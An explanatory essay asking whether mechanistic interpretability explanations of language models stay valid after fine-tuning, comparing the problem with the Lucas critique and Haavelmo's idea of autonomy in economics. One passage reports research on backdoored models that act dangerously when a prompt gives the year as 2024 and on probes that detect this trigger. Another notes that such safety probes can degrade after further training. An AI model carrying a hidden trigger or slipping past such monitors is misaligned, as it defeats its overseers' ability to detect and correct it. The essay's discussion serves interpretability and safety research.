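# Do mechanistic explanations of AI models stay valid after fine-tuning and policy shifts?

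## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what can change after it is made

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the parts and computations inside it. Researchers in the field mostly study large language models. Developers design how such a model learns, but nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so interpretability researchers try to recover those rules afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses.

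Researchers want a mechanistic explanation to do more than describe a network. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on philosophers of science, who define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. On their account, knowing the mechanism helps one to change the phenomenon. Both accounts imply that a mechanistic explanation includes claims about cases nobody has examined yet.

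The evidence for a mechanistic explanation is usually narrower than the claim it supports. A researcher fits the explanation to one kind of prompt and one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. The developer then continues training the model, and users enter other kinds of prompts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model. Economists have a similar worry, known as the Lucas critique, that relations estimated under one policy can fail under another.

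### A transformer's forward pass

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

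new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

Attn is a set of attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It gives each of these positions a weight proportional to exp(query · key / √d), where d is the number of entries in the query vector. It then applies a linear map to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design sets negative numbers to zero. Roughly speaking, MLP blocks transform information and retrieve stored facts.

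After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Since every layer only adds, the final stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one head or block contributed.

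### What researchers look for inside

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components that researchers consider causally responsible for a behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a two-layer model, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the final B, a second head, called the induction head, attends to the position carrying that information and raises the logit of the token there, C.

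A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of the model's intermediate vectors) that researchers take to stand for one concept. If a model has a feature for the colour blue, its activations should point further along that direction when the text concerns something blue, and pushing them along it should make the model more likely to talk about blue things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are coordinates of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Williams and colleagues note that the word "feature" often blurs the internal vehicle of a representation with its content. The difference matters once training resumes, because a model could go on representing blue (the content) while the direction that carries it (the vehicle) rotates.

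Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each a direction in activation space, from a large learned dictionary. For activations with 4,096 numbers per token, an SAE might learn 32,768 directions and use 32 of them on each token. A person or another model then labels a direction by reading the passages where it is most active.

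To train a linear probe, a researcher instead starts with a concept. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with a hidden trigger, such as one that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its average activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". Projecting new activations onto that difference separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

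Steering partly closes that gap. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. An activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. To find a direction for refusal, researchers subtract the average activation on prompts the model complies with from the average on prompts it refuses. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, and removing it makes the model refuse less often. This is evidence that the direction causally influences refusal, though other structures may also contribute to refusal.

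### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

To measure a component's causal effect, researchers either remove its output (ablation) or replace it with the output from another run (activation patching). *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the well-known test sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". If replacing one attention head's output in the first run with its output from the corrupted run shrinks Mary's lead over John, that head matters to the task.

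Testing a whole circuit works the other way round. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and sees how much of the performance is left. The simplest score is the faithfulness ratio,

faithfulness = F(circuit) / F(model),

where F is some measure of performance. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models sentences that place seven objects in seven lettered boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. Goat-7B, a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, answered correctly 82% of the time. With every attention head outside a certain circuit ablated, it still managed 73%. The faithfulness is 0.73 / 0.82 = 0.89.

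The ratio can't always be read as a percentage. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the model gets 90% right and the circuit 70%. The plain ratio is 0.78, but a model with everything ablated would get about 50% by guessing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both numbers, which here gives 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. Ratios can also exceed 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), the circuit scored 3.48 on one type of sentence that invites a misreading at first, because the ablated parts had been suppressing the effect. The score also depends on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing the outputs of nodes outside the circuit with outputs from other prompts gave systematically lower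 scores than replacing them with averages. A comparison of faithfulness before and after training therefore means little unless the researcher uses the same formula and ablation method both times.

### What post-training optimises

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training, and most of it takes one of three forms.

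In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with answers they approve of and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. The loss for an answer y to a prompt x is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer's tokens. Pretraining uses the same next-token loss, but on a much larger and less selective set of texts. The loss covers every token of the supplied answers but provides no direct information about the mistakes the model would make when writing its own answers.

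Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises −log σ(β[log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]), where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β is a constant. σ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios and falls as that difference grows, so the preferred answer can become less probable if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

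Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. A reward function r scores each answer y to a prompt x, and training raises the expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p‖p₀). Here KL measures how far the output probabilities of the model being trained, p, differ from those of the earlier model, p₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a calculation is right or code runs. Specialists call the model being trained the policy, and a policy shift is a change in how it responds.

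All three objectives depend on the model only through its output probabilities. None includes a term that preserves a circuit or a direction, and even the KL penalty constrains only the outputs. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the model's internals stay the same.

### Two kinds of change, and five things that may persist

A mechanistic explanation can go out of date when the model's weights or inputs change. Further training changes the weights, and so does compression, in which developers store the weights with fewer digits or delete some of them to make the model cheaper to run. The inputs can change even when the weights stay the same, because a deployed model receives text in languages and formats, and from users, that were absent from the prompts the researcher used to build the explanation. Weights and inputs often change together, because a language model takes its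 own earlier tokens as input, so training that changes its answers also changes its later inputs. To isolate the effect of the weights, a researcher has to run the checkpoints from before and after the change on the same fixed text.

"Does the explanation still hold?" is really several questions, since at least five things may persist or fail to:

1. Which components matter to the behaviour.
2. Which direction carries a given concept.
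3. What a component does with the information it receives, such as copying a name or looking up a position.
4. How strongly it acts.
5. Whether the explanation, taken as a whole, still predicts what the model will do.

A model's components can change while the algorithm they carry out stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160m, a small open model, through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. One of its attention heads (layer 4, head 6) learned to copy the correct name in the John-and-Mary task after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped doing so at about 30 billion. Another head, which supplied the next item in sequences such as dates, faded late in training as a head in a different layer took over. Performance on the tasks held steady. The researchers also worked out the steps of the name-copying algorithm at the end of training and measured how much of the behaviour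 depended on each step at each checkpoint. Those measures stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The study covered only pretraining on a uniform mix of text, so it doesn't show how often post-training changes the components but not the algorithm.

The same components can also take on a different function. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt in which induction heads turned during training into heads that infer a task from the examples in a prompt. After such a change, a list of important heads could look much the same even though the account of what they do had become wrong.

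Strength can also change on its own. In the box task, Prakash and colleagues found that the heads that fetch the object's name did the same job in Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from, but did it better. Run alone, the circuit answered 66% of questions correctly in Llama-7B and 73% in Goat-7B. A forecast of Goat-7B's accuracy based on the original circuit would have been wrong, even though it relied on the right heads.

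### The transfer test and the refit test

A researcher can check an explanation against a changed model in two ways. In a transfer test, they apply the explanation unchanged to the new checkpoint or inputs. In a refit test, they run the same discovery method again and compare the new explanation with the original.

Prakash and colleagues did both. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and applied it as it stood to three fine-tuned descendants. Its faithfulness was 0.97 in a model tuned on user conversations, and 0.89 and 0.88 in two models tuned on arithmetic, while random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. When they then searched the two arithmetic models afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The transfer test had shown that the old circuit still did most of the work. It could not show what did the rest. (Some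 of the growth may come from the search itself, since the method ranks heads but gives no clear rule for how many to keep.)

A failed transfer test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the mechanism may have disappeared or may only have moved. An explanation that named layer 4, head 6 in Pythia-160m would have failed at 30 billion tokens although the algorithm was intact. The same ambiguity applies to probes and SAEs, because different checkpoints can encode the same information along different directions. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or SAE trained at one checkpoint degrades when applied to another. A probe used as a safety monitor has stopped working in either case, so the distinction matters to its user only when they retrain it.

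A refit test can find a mechanism that has moved, but its results are noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a discovered circuit depends on the estimation procedure as well as the model, and that researchers seldom publish error bars for it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed only the prompts, not the model. New samples from the same distribution gave somewhat different circuits. When they reworded the sentences in a grammar task for GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them.

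The overlap between two circuits can mislead whether it is high or low. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two discovery methods applied to the same task in the same model gave circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with an overlap of only 0.23. Yet one of those methods, applied to two different tasks, gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. If a circuit found after fine-tuning overlaps the old one by half, the mechanism may have survived, or the method may just pick out the same general-purpose components for almost any task.

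A refit comparison therefore needs baselines. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits found separately before and after fine-tuning, and also scores how much a circuit changes under perturbation. A stricter design would rerun the search on the old checkpoint with new prompts, and on the new checkpoint with an unrelated task. The mechanism has plausibly changed if the circuits from the two checkpoints differ more than the old checkpoint's circuits differ across prompt sets. It has plausibly survived if the circuits from the two checkpoints are more alike than circuits for unrelated tasks.

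## The Lucas critique and how it applies to trained networks

By the early 1970s many economists used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. They estimated a model from past data, entered a proposed policy, and treated the output as a forecast of the policy's effects. These models contained a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, which implied that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that such simulations gave no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well the models forecast the next few quarters. The encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) still uses the Phillips curve as the classic example of the mistake.

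### Lucas's argument

The standard practice rested on an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for the policy variables, ε for random shocks, and θ for the parameters that the economist estimates. To evaluate a policy, the economist entered a new path for x and left θ alone. Lucas objected to leaving θ alone, for these reasons:

1. θ summarises people's decision rules, such as how much households spend out of their income.
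2. People choose the rules that serve them best, given the policy they expect.
3. Under a different policy, different rules serve them best.
4. A new policy therefore changes θ, and a forecast that uses the old θ will be wrong.

Better estimation would not help. Lucas argued that the policy change alters the true structure, so an economist who knew the old θ exactly would make the same mistake.

The error can be large. Earlier researchers had estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' demand for equipment, assuming that firms consider any credit permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method implied. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this ratio somewhat.

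### An example with inflation

Suppose that output, measured as a percentage deviation from its normal level, follows

y = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods. For many years inflation has varied around 2%, and people have expected 2%. A regression on those years finds

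y = −1 + 0.5 × inflation.

The equation fits well, and it predicts y = 2 if the central bank raises inflation to 6%. That may happen at first, but once people expect 6%, y averages 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, and a new regression finds y = −3 + 0.5 × inflation. The intercept always equaled −0.5 times expected inflation, but nobody could see this while expectations stayed at 2%.

The slope can change too. In the model on which this example is based, Lucas derives the slope as

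β × τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where β measures how readily suppliers shift production from one period to another, τ² is the variance of prices in one market relative to the rest, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If β = 1 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5. If erratic monetary policy triples σ², the slope falls to 0.25, because suppliers learn that a surprising price probably reflects general inflation. Lucas expected β and τ² to stay roughly constant when policy changed. Economists call such quantities deep parameters.

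Lucas proposed estimating a function θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, instead of treating θ as fixed. In the example, if λ is the inflation rate the central bank maintains and people know it, the intercept is −0.5λ. An economist who knows this can predict the intercept of −3 before the policy changes. Lucas thought such predictions were possible only when people understand the new rule. After a series of unannounced decisions with no pattern, he expected θ to change in ways no one could forecast.

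He also explained why the models had forecast so well. Forecasters adjusted an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors ran in one direction. Someone who did this in the example would move the intercept from −1 towards −3 and soon forecast accurately again. Yet every version of the equation would still imply that more inflation brings more output. Researchers who retrain a probe after every round of fine-tuning are in much the same position, because they can infer little from a run of accurate probes about whether the current one will stay accurate after the next round.

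### The critique as a claim about learned models

*Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* (Marcellino and Salmon, 2001) presents the problem in three equations. In slightly different notation, and leaving out the random terms, people respond to the policy they expect, y(t+1) = b × E[x(t+1)], and policy depends on its previous value, x(t+1) = c × x(t). Together these give the relationship seen in the data, y(t+1) = bc × x(t). If b = 2 and c = 0.5, a regression finds a coefficient of 1. If the government changes c to 0.9, the true coefficient becomes 1.8. To work this out, an economist needs to know b and c separately, not just their product.

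Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, extends the point to world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict an environment. Xu simulated economies from DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, in which households and firms make the best decisions they can given the policy rule. Suppose the next state is G(x, p(x), ε; θ), where x is now the current state, p is the policy rule and G is the mechanism through which policy acts. A network that has learned G can predict what happens under a new rule once that rule replaces p, but a network that has only fitted the combination of G and the old p gives biased predictions. Xu adds that where people's choices depend on the whole future course of policy, G itself changes with the rule, and someone has to solve the economic model again.

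Xu then trained five kinds of predictor under one policy and tested them under another. In a simple economy where the new policy made government spending higher and more persistent, their errors rose from less than 0.1 standard deviations to between 0.69 and 2.9. In three other economies, the new policy kept the economy within the range of states it had already visited, and the errors were at most 0.28 standard deviations. The size of the errors therefore depended partly on whether the new policy moved the economy into states it had not visited before.

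Training on simulated data from many policies reduced the errors in the spending example to between 0.02 and 0.30. Xu points out that those data covered the policies in the test, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks had learned a mechanism they could recombine. Explanations that simplify a mechanism may also fail under large changes. A linear approximation to the true economic model predicted the effects of extreme shocks with an error of about 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for an ordinary neural network. The approximation had the right kind of structure, but it was accurate only near the point where Xu had made it.

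### From economies to networks

Machine-learning researchers have mostly discussed the Lucas critique in contexts other than mechanistic explanation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents it as a problem of how we can know a model, since a policy may invalidate the data behind the model. *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares economic forecasting with machine-learning systems whose predictions change the behaviour of the people they are about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions the critique as a close relative of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The Lucas critique can apply without anyone using the regularity for control, so a probe could fail after fine-tuning even if nobody had trained the model against the probe.

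No published paper seems to apply the critique to circuits, so what follows is an analogy. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| In Lucas's economy | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| Policy | Training objective and training data |
| People's decision rules | Circuits and other learned mechanisms |
| The economist's estimated parameters | The researcher's explanation, such as a list of attention heads or a probe's weights |
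| Deep parameters, such as tastes and technology | Architecture, learning rate and lasting regularities of the data |

Training favours mechanisms that lower the loss on the training data. With a different loss or different data, other mechanisms may do better, and an explanation of the old ones may fail. Looking inside the network doesn't avoid this problem, because the circuits correspond to the decision rules that Lucas expected to change.

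The analogy fits changes in the weights much better than changes in the inputs. A frozen network's decision rules stay the same, so a complete description of its computation would hold for any input. If an explanation of a frozen network fails on new prompts, the explanation must have left something out or simplified too much. Xu's linear approximation failed for that reason, without any change in policy.

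The deep parameters are the weakest part of the mapping. Xu requires that they stay constant when the policy rule changes. Architecture usually stays constant, since ordinary fine-tuning keeps the same layers and heads. Developers often choose a different learning rate for fine-tuning, so the learning rate doesn't meet the requirement. Regularities of the data belong partly on the policy side of the table because developers decide how much code or conversation to include, though almost any large body of text contains grammar and repeated phrases.

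Circuits that depend on such widespread regularities might last longer than others. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that induction heads and similar circuits recur across models and scales, and interprets this as a sign that their functions are stable. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers pretrain most language models on similar text with the same objective, and the same circuits would recur even if they depended entirely on that text and objective. Similarly, an economist could find similar Phillips curves in ten countries whose central banks all kept inflation near 2%, even if those curves would change under a different policy.

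### Foresight, starting weights and interventions

Lucas's people look ahead. If the government announces an income tax surcharge and says that it is temporary, households at once begin to spend a larger share of what they have left, because their long-run income has hardly fallen. Gradient descent has no such foresight. Each step changes the weights according to the loss on examples already drawn, so a developer's plan to fine-tune a model next month leaves its circuits as they are today. (A capable model may reason about its future training and act on its conclusions, but it does so with its present weights.)

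The critique doesn't depend on foresight, though. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that parameters can be unstable for reasons unrelated to people's expectations about an announced policy. Suppose that in the inflation example people ignore announcements and each year move their expectation a quarter of the way toward that year's actual inflation. After the move to 6%, expected inflation goes from 2% to 3%, 3.75% and 4.3%, and output falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, still ending up at 0. The old regression is right in the first year and then becomes steadily less accurate.

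This version resembles fine-tuning more closely than Lucas's own. In Lucas's version, people work out the best rule for the new policy, whereas fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and may stop long before it reaches the best solution for the new objective. If the economy were frozen after two adjustments, the intercept would be about −1.9, which is not the best value under either policy. To predict a fine-tuned circuit, a researcher may therefore need to know the original weights and the length of training as well as the new objective. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports results consistent with this. In models fine-tuned on mathematical tasks that they initially did badly, the circuits changed less and less as training went on, and connections between components changed more than the components themselves.

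The Lucas critique also applies to experiments, although Lucas aimed it at regressions on historical data. Circuit researchers run experiments, which are necessary for validating a circuit according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Experiments do rule out some mistakes, such as taking a component that merely correlates with a behaviour for one that produces it. But a central bank could pick years at random, surprise the public with 3% inflation when people expect 2%, and find that output rises by 0.5. That would be a true causal effect, yet the bank would be wrong to conclude that a permanent move to 6% raises output by 2, because people would come to expect the higher inflation. The experiment measures an effect under fixed expectations, just as activation patching measures an effect under fixed weights.

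In economics, according to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), the Lucas critique depends on whether people perceive an intervention as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a change that alters their decision rules. Ablation and patching disturb a network whose rules stay fixed, but further training can alter those rules.

Noise in refit tests is a separate problem from changes in the mechanism. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that equivalent examples can yield a substantially different circuit, but in that case only the estimate has changed. Better methods and more examples could reduce this noise, but they would not stop training from changing the mechanism.

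Interpretability researchers have a major advantage over economists, who can't rerun the 1970s with a different central bank. A researcher with access to the weights can copy a checkpoint, fine-tune the copies on different data and see how each change affects the circuit. The researcher could then estimate something like Lucas's θ(λ) directly, at least for the kinds of training they have the resources to run.

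Economists have also questioned whether decision rules must change when policy does. Marcellino and Salmon argue that fully rational people would have allowed for possible policy changes when they first chose their rules, so a new policy gives them no reason to choose again. People may also prefer robust rules, which perform acceptably across a range of conditions instead of perfectly under one. Similarly, if a network's pretraining data were varied enough that it already had a mechanism for the new task, fine-tuning could have little to rebuild. Marcellino and Salmon also call it "poor scientific method" to apply a theory's implications to an empirical model without evidence that the theory is relevant. The same warning applies to concluding from the Lucas critique, without testing, that circuits can't survive fine-tuning.

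### Modest policy changes and light fine-tuning

Economists who accept the critique still use estimated relations for small policy changes. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, explain when this is reasonable. They separate the direct effect of a policy, with people's beliefs about the policy regime held fixed, from the further effect of a change in those beliefs. An intervention is modest if it doesn't shift the beliefs much. The estimated relations then still give good forecasts, even if the direct effect is large.

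To see which interventions are modest, Leeper and Zha simulated an economy that switches between two regimes, with average money growth of about 3% and 13% a year. People observe money growth but have to infer the regime. In one simulation, the central bank added a monetary shock of two thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. In another, it added shocks of eight standard deviations a month for four months, for the same total. After four years, the effect on output through people's beliefs was 3.5 times the normal variation in direct effects with the small, persistent shocks, and 0.17 times with the large, brief ones. The large shocks briefly made people almost certain that the regime had changed, but they returned to their old beliefs once the shocks ended.

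Leeper and Zha also proposed a warning sign that an adviser could compute without observing beliefs. They divide an intervention's projected direct effect by its normal variation and consider the intervention suspect when the result is near 2 or above. The measure can give false alarms. When they brought the two regimes closer together, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the small persistent shocks still scored 3.3 for output even though the effect through beliefs almost vanished. Economists still follow the same general approach. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes forecasts based on unannounced policy shocks as sensible for modest interventions over short horizons, but open to Lucas's objection when the interventions are large or long.

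Light fine-tuning may be modest in this sense. Briefly training a model on data similar to what it has already seen might change how strongly a circuit acts but leave the circuit itself in place. How much the model's answers change is an unreliable guide to whether fine-tuning was modest, because in Leeper and Zha's simulations large effects on economic output occurred with almost no change in beliefs. A better check would compare how much a circuit's measured effects change after fine-tuning with how much they vary across prompt samples on the original checkpoint.

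But their finding about large, brief interventions doesn't apply to networks, because it depends on people returning to their old beliefs when the shocks end, whereas a network's weights don't return to their old values when training stops. A short but intense round of fine-tuning could therefore leave an explanation inaccurate, and so could many small updates in the same direction.

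## What would make an explanation structural

Forty years before Lucas published his critique, economists were asking which of their relations would survive a change of policy. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch explained the difference between "structural" and "confluent" relations at a meeting in Oxford in 1936, as Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer recount in *Frisch and the Probability Approach*. Two years later he wrote a memorandum on the subject, which Hendry and Morgan (2012) published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. His colleague Trygve Haavelmo then developed the idea, and Haavelmo's version applies to neural networks with few changes.

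### Autonomy

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, used a car to illustrate what he called the autonomy of a relation. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and can use it to drive at a chosen speed. But this relation has very little autonomy. It may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, because it holds only while many other relations hold too, some of them temporary. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

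An economist derives a confluent relation by combining two or more other relations. It is never more autonomous than those relations, and usually less. In the induction circuit, for example, the claim "the model continues A B C A B with C" depends on both heads, while the claim "the second head raises the logit of whichever token it attends to" depends only on the second. If fine-tuning disrupts the first head, the first claim may fail while the second stays true.

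To measure a relation's autonomy, Haavelmo imagined the class Ω of all structures the economy might have in any practically conceivable situation. The relation holds in a subclass ω of these structures, and the larger ω is compared with Ω, the more autonomous the relation. Autonomy differs from persistence, because a fragile relation can last for decades if the changes that would break it never happen. Similarly, a circuit can survive five rounds of fine-tuning because all five were mild.

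Haavelmo also explained how researchers come to prefer fragile relations. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, while its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular dataset comes from it. A factor with large potential influence has no factual influence if it stayed constant in the data, so the economist drops it, and the simpler equation fits well until the factor changes. Circuit discovery can go wrong in the same way. An attention head that acts only when a prompt gives the year as 2024 has no effect on prompts set in 2023, so a researcher who uses only 2023 prompts will leave it out of the circuit.

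Economists have also used "autonomy" in a second sense, in which a relation is autonomous if one can take it out of one model and insert it in another. A contributor to *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, the proceedings of a study week on econometrics, attributed this sense to Tjalling Koopmans. Interpretability researchers can do this by replacing one head's weights in a new checkpoint with those from the old one. If the new model still performs the task, the rest of its network can still supply the inputs the old head depends on and use its output.

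### Invariance to which changes

Haavelmo called autonomy "a highly relative concept", and Leonid Hurwicz built this relativity into the definition of structure in 1962. Heckman (2010) explains in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that a structural relationship in the original sense is invariant to a class of policy interventions and gives valid forecasts for policies in that class. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust worries about the whole approach because truly policy-invariant parameters may not exist. The relative definition partly answers this worry, since some parameters may stay fixed under the policies a government is actually considering even if none stays fixed under every policy.

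Heckman also revives Jacob Marschak's 1953 suggestion that many policy questions require only a combination of parameters that stays the same when policy changes. Economists can often estimate this combination more easily than its parts. Similarly, in an attention head, one matrix turns the residual stream into value vectors, and another maps their weighted sum back into the stream. Only the product of the two matrices affects what the head writes, and training could change both matrices without changing their product. A researcher who wants to know what the head copies can therefore study the product alone.

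In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward made invariance a condition of explanation in general. On his account, a generalisation can explain something if it would continue to hold under interventions. An intervention changes one variable, X, in such a way that any resulting change in another variable, Y, comes about only through X. The generalisation doesn't have to be a universal law. It can have exceptions outside some domain, and it can be more or less invariant.

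Woodward's example is a barometer, whose readings predict storms because both depend on atmospheric pressure. If someone repeatedly fixes the dial at randomly chosen readings, the readings stop predicting storms. A linear probe may likewise predict a model's behavior without detecting its cause, and steering along the probe's direction is one way to test this. But Woodward's conditions also exclude manipulations that affect the outcome by another route, as when patients recover because they know they are receiving a drug. If a "refusal" direction also carries information about violence, steering along it could change the answer through that information instead of through refusal.

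Fine-tuning is not an intervention in Woodward's sense. An intervention on one cause of an effect must leave the relationships between that effect and its other causes unchanged, and fine-tuning can alter those relationships throughout the network. Cartwright observes that invariance under intervention has become a hallmark of correct causal claims, although people usually assume the connection without arguing for it. In neural networks, a causal claim can be correct for the current weights and still fail to hold after further training.

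### A definition

Let E be an explanation that a researcher fitted to a model with weights w₀, and let U be a class of changes. For each change u in U, w(u) is the model's weights afterwards, and d(E, w(u)) is the error of E's predictions about the changed model. Then E is structural for U, within a bound δ, if

d(E, w(u)) ≤ δ for every u in U.

If the inputs change too, the researcher measures the error on the new inputs.

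Anyone who calls an explanation structural should therefore state what it predicts, how they measure the error, and what δ and U are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the related point that one can interpret a single network only at a given precision, under a given measure of precision, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a larger δ than someone who wants a safety guarantee.

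Fine-tuning can make one claim about a circuit false while another stays true. For the box-task circuit from Llama-7B, the claim "this circuit's faithfulness is at least 0.85" held in all three fine-tuned models, but the claim "this circuit alone answers 66% of questions, give or take 5 percentage points" failed in Goat-7B, where the circuit answered 73%.

An explanation can also be structural if it changes by a known rule. The researcher states a rule g in advance and predicts the changed model from g(E, u) instead of E. Lucas's function θ(λ) was a rule of this kind. Suppose a head raises the correct answer's logit by 2.0, and the rule adds 0.1 for every thousand fine-tuning examples. After 5,000 examples, the rule predicts 2.5. If the measured effect is 2.4 and δ is 0.2, the rule succeeds, while the fixed explanation is off by 0.4 and fails.

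The rule may use a description of the training, such as its data, objective and length, but not measurements of the new model's internals. Otherwise "run the discovery method again" would count as a rule, and nearly every explanation would be structural. The definition should also require an explanation to predict better than a simple baseline both before and after the change. This excludes empty claims such as "the last layer affects the output", which would survive almost any training run but predicts very little.

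### Testing for invariance

*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) separates five things economists have meant by identifying a coefficient. The coefficient may fit the data, measure the effect of a particular shock, be the only value consistent with an assumed model, stay the same when policy changes, or belong to a range the evidence allows. Interpretability results vary similarly. A probe's accuracy measures fit, and a patching result measures the effect of a particular disturbance. Neither establishes that the relation it measures would survive a change in training.

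Data from a single policy regime cannot establish that an explanation is structural either. Vansteenberghe cites a 1976 demonstration by Thomas Sargent, who constructed two equations that fit equally well under one policy, though only one still holds under a new policy. Similarly, two circuits could be equally faithful at one checkpoint but not at another, so a researcher has to look at more than one checkpoint.

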